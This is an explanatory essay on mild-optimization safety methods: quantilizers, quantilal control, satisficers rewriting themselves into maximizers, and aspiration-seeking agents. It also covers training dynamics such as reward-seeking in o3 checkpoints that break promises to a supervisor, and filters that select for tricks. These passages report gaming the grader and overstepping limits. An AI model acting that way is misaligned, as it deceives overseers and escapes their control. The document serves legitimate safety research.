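Drawing from the top 10% makes any option at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution. If an agent draws this way at each of ten steps, the factors multiply, and a course of action can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and a person who has taken the earlier steps takes the next one a tenth of the time. A person would complete the plan once in ten billion tries. An agent that draws from the top tenth of actions at each step would always complete it if the proxy ranks the harmful step first every time, because that step fills the whole top tenth. An agent that instead draws once from the top tenth of complete plans would carry it out at most once in a billion tries.

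The factors matter only when the harm depends on a combination of steps. If each decision causes separate harm and doesn't affect later decisions, the total expected harm is still at most ten times the ordinary total. This limit applies to a program that answers ten unrelated questions, but not to an agent that takes ten steps to gain access to a server.

The next table assumes that the score at each of the ten steps follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores are independent and are added together.

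| Rule | Average total score | Highest factor for a course of action |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0 | 1 |
| Top 10% at each step | 17.5 | 10 billion |
| Top 79% at each step | 3.6 | 10 |
| Top 10% of complete plans | 5.5 | 10 |

For the same cap, drawing from complete plans scores higher than selecting weakly at each step. But it scores less than a third of what the agent would score by drawing from the top 10% every time.

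Randomizing over whole sequences of decisions is also harder to compute. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences. A developer could sample 100 of them and pick one at random from the best ten, but would have to predict how each of the 100 would turn out before the agent acts. If the world can respond to each step in two ways, a complete plan has to specify what to do in 1,023 situations.

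### Limiting the time spent in each state

Quantilal control limits how much time an agent spends in each state, or situation, so it doesn't have to rank complete plans. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) proves that a computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The method compares the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, with a reference policy σ, such as a record of how people behave. It picks the policy that maximizes

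average reward − η × maxₛ [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)]

Here Z_π(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and Z_σ(s) is the same share under the reference policy. The subtracted term is the quantilizer's worst case applied to states, and η is the upper limit on the average hidden cost under the reference policy.

Suppose people driving a delivery van spend 70% of their time on main roads, 20% on side streets and 10% on a shortcut, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Suppose also that η is 0.15 and the agent can divide its time freely among the routes.

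| How the agent divides its time | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people do | 1.40 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Two-thirds side streets, one-third shortcut | 2.33 | 3.3 | 1.83 |
| Always the shortcut | 3.00 | 10 | 1.50 |

The middle row is the best possible division, and it is the same as drawing from the top 30% of the reference policy's time. When roads or other constraints limit how the agent can move between states, the best division is no longer a simple top fraction, but the same formula applies.

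The guarantee covers a harmful sequence of steps only if the states record how far along that sequence the agent is. Recording the entire history would work, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the number of steps, so even a method that is fast relative to the number of states would be slow in practice. The calculation also requires knowing how actions lead from one state to another. The agent is not allowed to enter any state that the reference policy never visits, which rules out new solutions as well as new dangers.

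### Would a satisficer build a maximizer?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer could easily turn itself into a maximizer. His satisficer accepts any plan with high enough expected utility, such as an expected nine paperclips. A maximizer with the same goal and abilities would get at least as much expected utility, so if the satisficer can reach its threshold at all, it can also reach it by handing the job to a maximizer. This may be easier than working out a detailed plan if the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple.

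This argument shows that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, which is less than the title claims. A satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing from the change.

A commenter, BruceyB, gave a case in which a satisficer does need to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to enter a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and take ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. If she makes herself a maximizer first, she will take the ten, and her expected total rises to nine.

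Sally could avoid rewriting herself by committing in advance to refuse the nine. Armstrong replies that an agent able to do this would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. That is true in the game show, where only one strategy reaches the threshold. When several do, the agent still needs some way to choose among them, and it doesn't have to pick the highest-scoring one.

How far the argument reaches depends on what "satisficer" means.

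| What the agent aims for | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|
| An expected total of at least nine | Yes, because a maximizer would also reach it |
| The highest expected total, counting nothing above nine | Partly, because the agent already maximizes a capped goal |
| A final total between nine and eleven | Not to an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot |
| The first acceptable plan it finds | Only if the search reaches a plan to build a maximizer early |

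An agent whose goal is capped at nine paperclips can have a reason not to build an uncapped maximizer. Suppose one plan makes 20 paperclips for certain, and another has a 90% chance of making an astronomical number and a 10% chance of making none. An uncapped maximizer would take the gamble, but the capped agent values the gamble at 8.1 and the safe plan at 9. The capped agent might still go to extremes to be certain it has nine paperclips, such as counting them endlessly. An agent that tries to maximize its chance of ending with between nine and eleven paperclips has the same problem.

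Drawing at random can make an agent less likely to build a maximizer, but how much it helps depends on the threshold. Suppose one in a million ordinary plans would build a maximizer, and these plans always score well. If the agent draws from the top tenth of ordinary plans, the chance of picking one is one in 100,000. But if the designer sets a threshold that only one in a million other plans can reach, about half the acceptable plans would build a maximizer, so a random draw gives little protection.

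Even a small chance adds up, because the agent has to build a maximizer only once. Over 100,000 independent draws from the top tenth, the chance that it builds one is about 63%, compared with about 10% if it copied ordinary plans.

### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

An upper limit on the target removes some of the incentive to overshoot. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, develop agents that try to keep an expected outcome inside a chosen range, which they call an aspiration. One of the four is Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. With a single measure of the outcome, their algorithm works roughly as follows:

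1. For each available action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach after taking it.
2. Pick an action freely, either at random or with the help of safety criteria.
3. If that action would miss the target, pick another that misses on the opposite side. Draw between the two with odds that bring the average back to the target, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.
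4. After acting, set a new target for the situation that results, so that the average over all possible results still meets the old one. Then repeat.

Suppose the target is an expected total of 6. The freely chosen action can lead to anything from 8 to 10, and another action to anything from 2 to 5. The agent can aim for 8 after the first and 5 after the second, and average 6 by taking the first with probability one-third and the second with probability two-thirds. Besides being a precaution, randomizing is necessary here because neither action alone could meet the target.

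The method can also handle several measures at once. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. With d measures, the algorithm uses d + 1 fixed reference policies to track what is achievable, instead of a lowest and a highest total.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected outcome will land in the target range if the range is achievable and the agent acts in a known, finite environment where it never returns to an earlier state. They also prove that the work at each step grows only polynomially with the number of measures. They could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures in numerical experiments on random decision trees with two actions per step. Those experiments tested speed and not safety. Early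 results with reinforcement learning suggest that the single-measure version can work without a complete model of the environment.

The guarantee covers only the average, so no single run in the example has to end at 6. More worryingly, if building a maximizer would give a total of 100 and doing nothing would give 0, an agent could reach an expected total of 6 by building the maximizer 6% of the time and doing nothing otherwise. A target range therefore doesn't answer Armstrong's argument unless something else makes building a maximizer unlikely.

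Dima and colleagues propose several safety criteria that could help. An agent could prefer actions whose results vary little, which would count heavily against the 6% gamble. It could also avoid states from which it could make the world very unpredictable, or stay close to a default policy learned from people. They recommend using the criteria to shift the odds of choosing each action, since fully optimizing any of them could cause the problem the design tries to avoid. Their paper doesn't test whether the criteria prevent harm.

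They also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. As with a quantilizer, this holds only if harmful actions are rare in the pool, but here the designer may have no base distribution to check.

### A selection rule doesn't change what a model has learned

Quantilizing and aiming for a range both control how a system chooses an action. If a language model proposes the options, its training determines which ones it proposes often.

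*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied whether training teaches models to seek high scores from their grader, the automated process that evaluates their outputs. Ordinary tests have trouble detecting this because a model that seeks high scores behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

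They therefore made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards. If the copies behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does. They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

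| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Later versions of the model also sided more with the grader across 14 coding tests, although the strength of the trend varied. Behavior changed comparatively little over training when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more willing to believe documents.

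The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find it. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

A random draw helps little once such a tendency is common. If 87% of a model's outputs break a promise and the grader scores them above the rest, every output drawn from the top 87%, or from any smaller top share, will break a promise.

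### Which traits spread during training

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that training makes more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the output itself, it reduces to

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

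Here s is how much of the trait an output has, ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before it, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when s and ω tend to rise together.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong. They rewarded only correct answers and measured how much the wrong suggestions swayed the model. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. The equation is true by definition for such traits, so the experiment shows that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. It doesn't show that they can predict a whole training run in advance.

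The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behavior's frequency before training and its advantage under the reward together predicted its spread better than frequency alone. A behavior that is rare at first spreads slowly, because it seldom comes up in training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure, since it could favor reward-seeking over narrower habits. For example, training on both coding and history questions can reinforce pleasing the grader more often than a habit that helps only with coding. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts very rare.

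Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that selection could favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### What a repeated filter selects for

Suppose a developer draws outputs at random from the top fraction q, trains the next model to copy them, and repeats this. In each round, ω is 1/q inside the pool and zero outside it, so a trait's new frequency is its frequency in the pool. If the copying is exact and the ranking stays the same, t rounds are equivalent to drawing once from the top qᵗ of the original outputs. For example, ten rounds with the top half are equivalent to drawing once from about the top 0.1%.

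In Gans's three-output example of the effect, output C has the highest proxy score but the lowest true value, and makes up 2% of the original outputs. The table compares keeping the top half in every round with keeping everything that scores at least 0.6.

| Rounds of training | Share of C, top half | True value, top half | True value, fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
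| 2 | 8% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The top-half rule helps once and then does increasing damage, because each round narrows the pool. The fixed standard removes nothing after the first round, because every remaining output already passes.

In practice, the same approach may pass on one task and fail on another. Suppose honest work passes a fixed standard 80% of the time and a trick passes every time. The trick's odds rise by a quarter each round, so if it starts at 1% of attempts, it reaches about 47% after 20 rounds. The filter therefore favors whatever passes most reliably, even with a fixed standard and an even draw among the options that pass.

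Chance can also remove useful variety. If the developer trains on only 100 drawn outputs, an approach that makes up 1% of the pool has a 37% chance of not appearing among them. Drawing a larger sample or always including some of the original data would reduce this risk.

### The pressure to narrow the pool

A developer can see every day that a wide pool lowers performance, but rarely sees its benefit. In the earlier trading example, drawing from the top 1% of plans instead of the top 10% raises average profit from $85,000 to $103,000, or an extra $18 million over 1,000 plans. In the worst case, the expected cost of crashes over those plans rises by $90 million, but there is still a 90% chance of no crash. Most developers who narrowed the pool would therefore see only the extra profit and might conclude that the wider pool had been a waste.

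Customers can add to this pressure without meaning to. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that selection continues after training, for example when a customer gives the next job to the AI agent that completed the last one. If customers can judge only visible results, they will tend to favor agents that draw from a narrower pool of options.

A developer can make this compounding harder to overlook by setting a single limit, covering both training and use, on how much more likely any output can become than in the original model. Three rounds of training on the top half, followed by a draw from the top tenth, can make an output up to 80 times as likely (2³ × 10). If the developer reports only the final draw, the factor appears to be 10.
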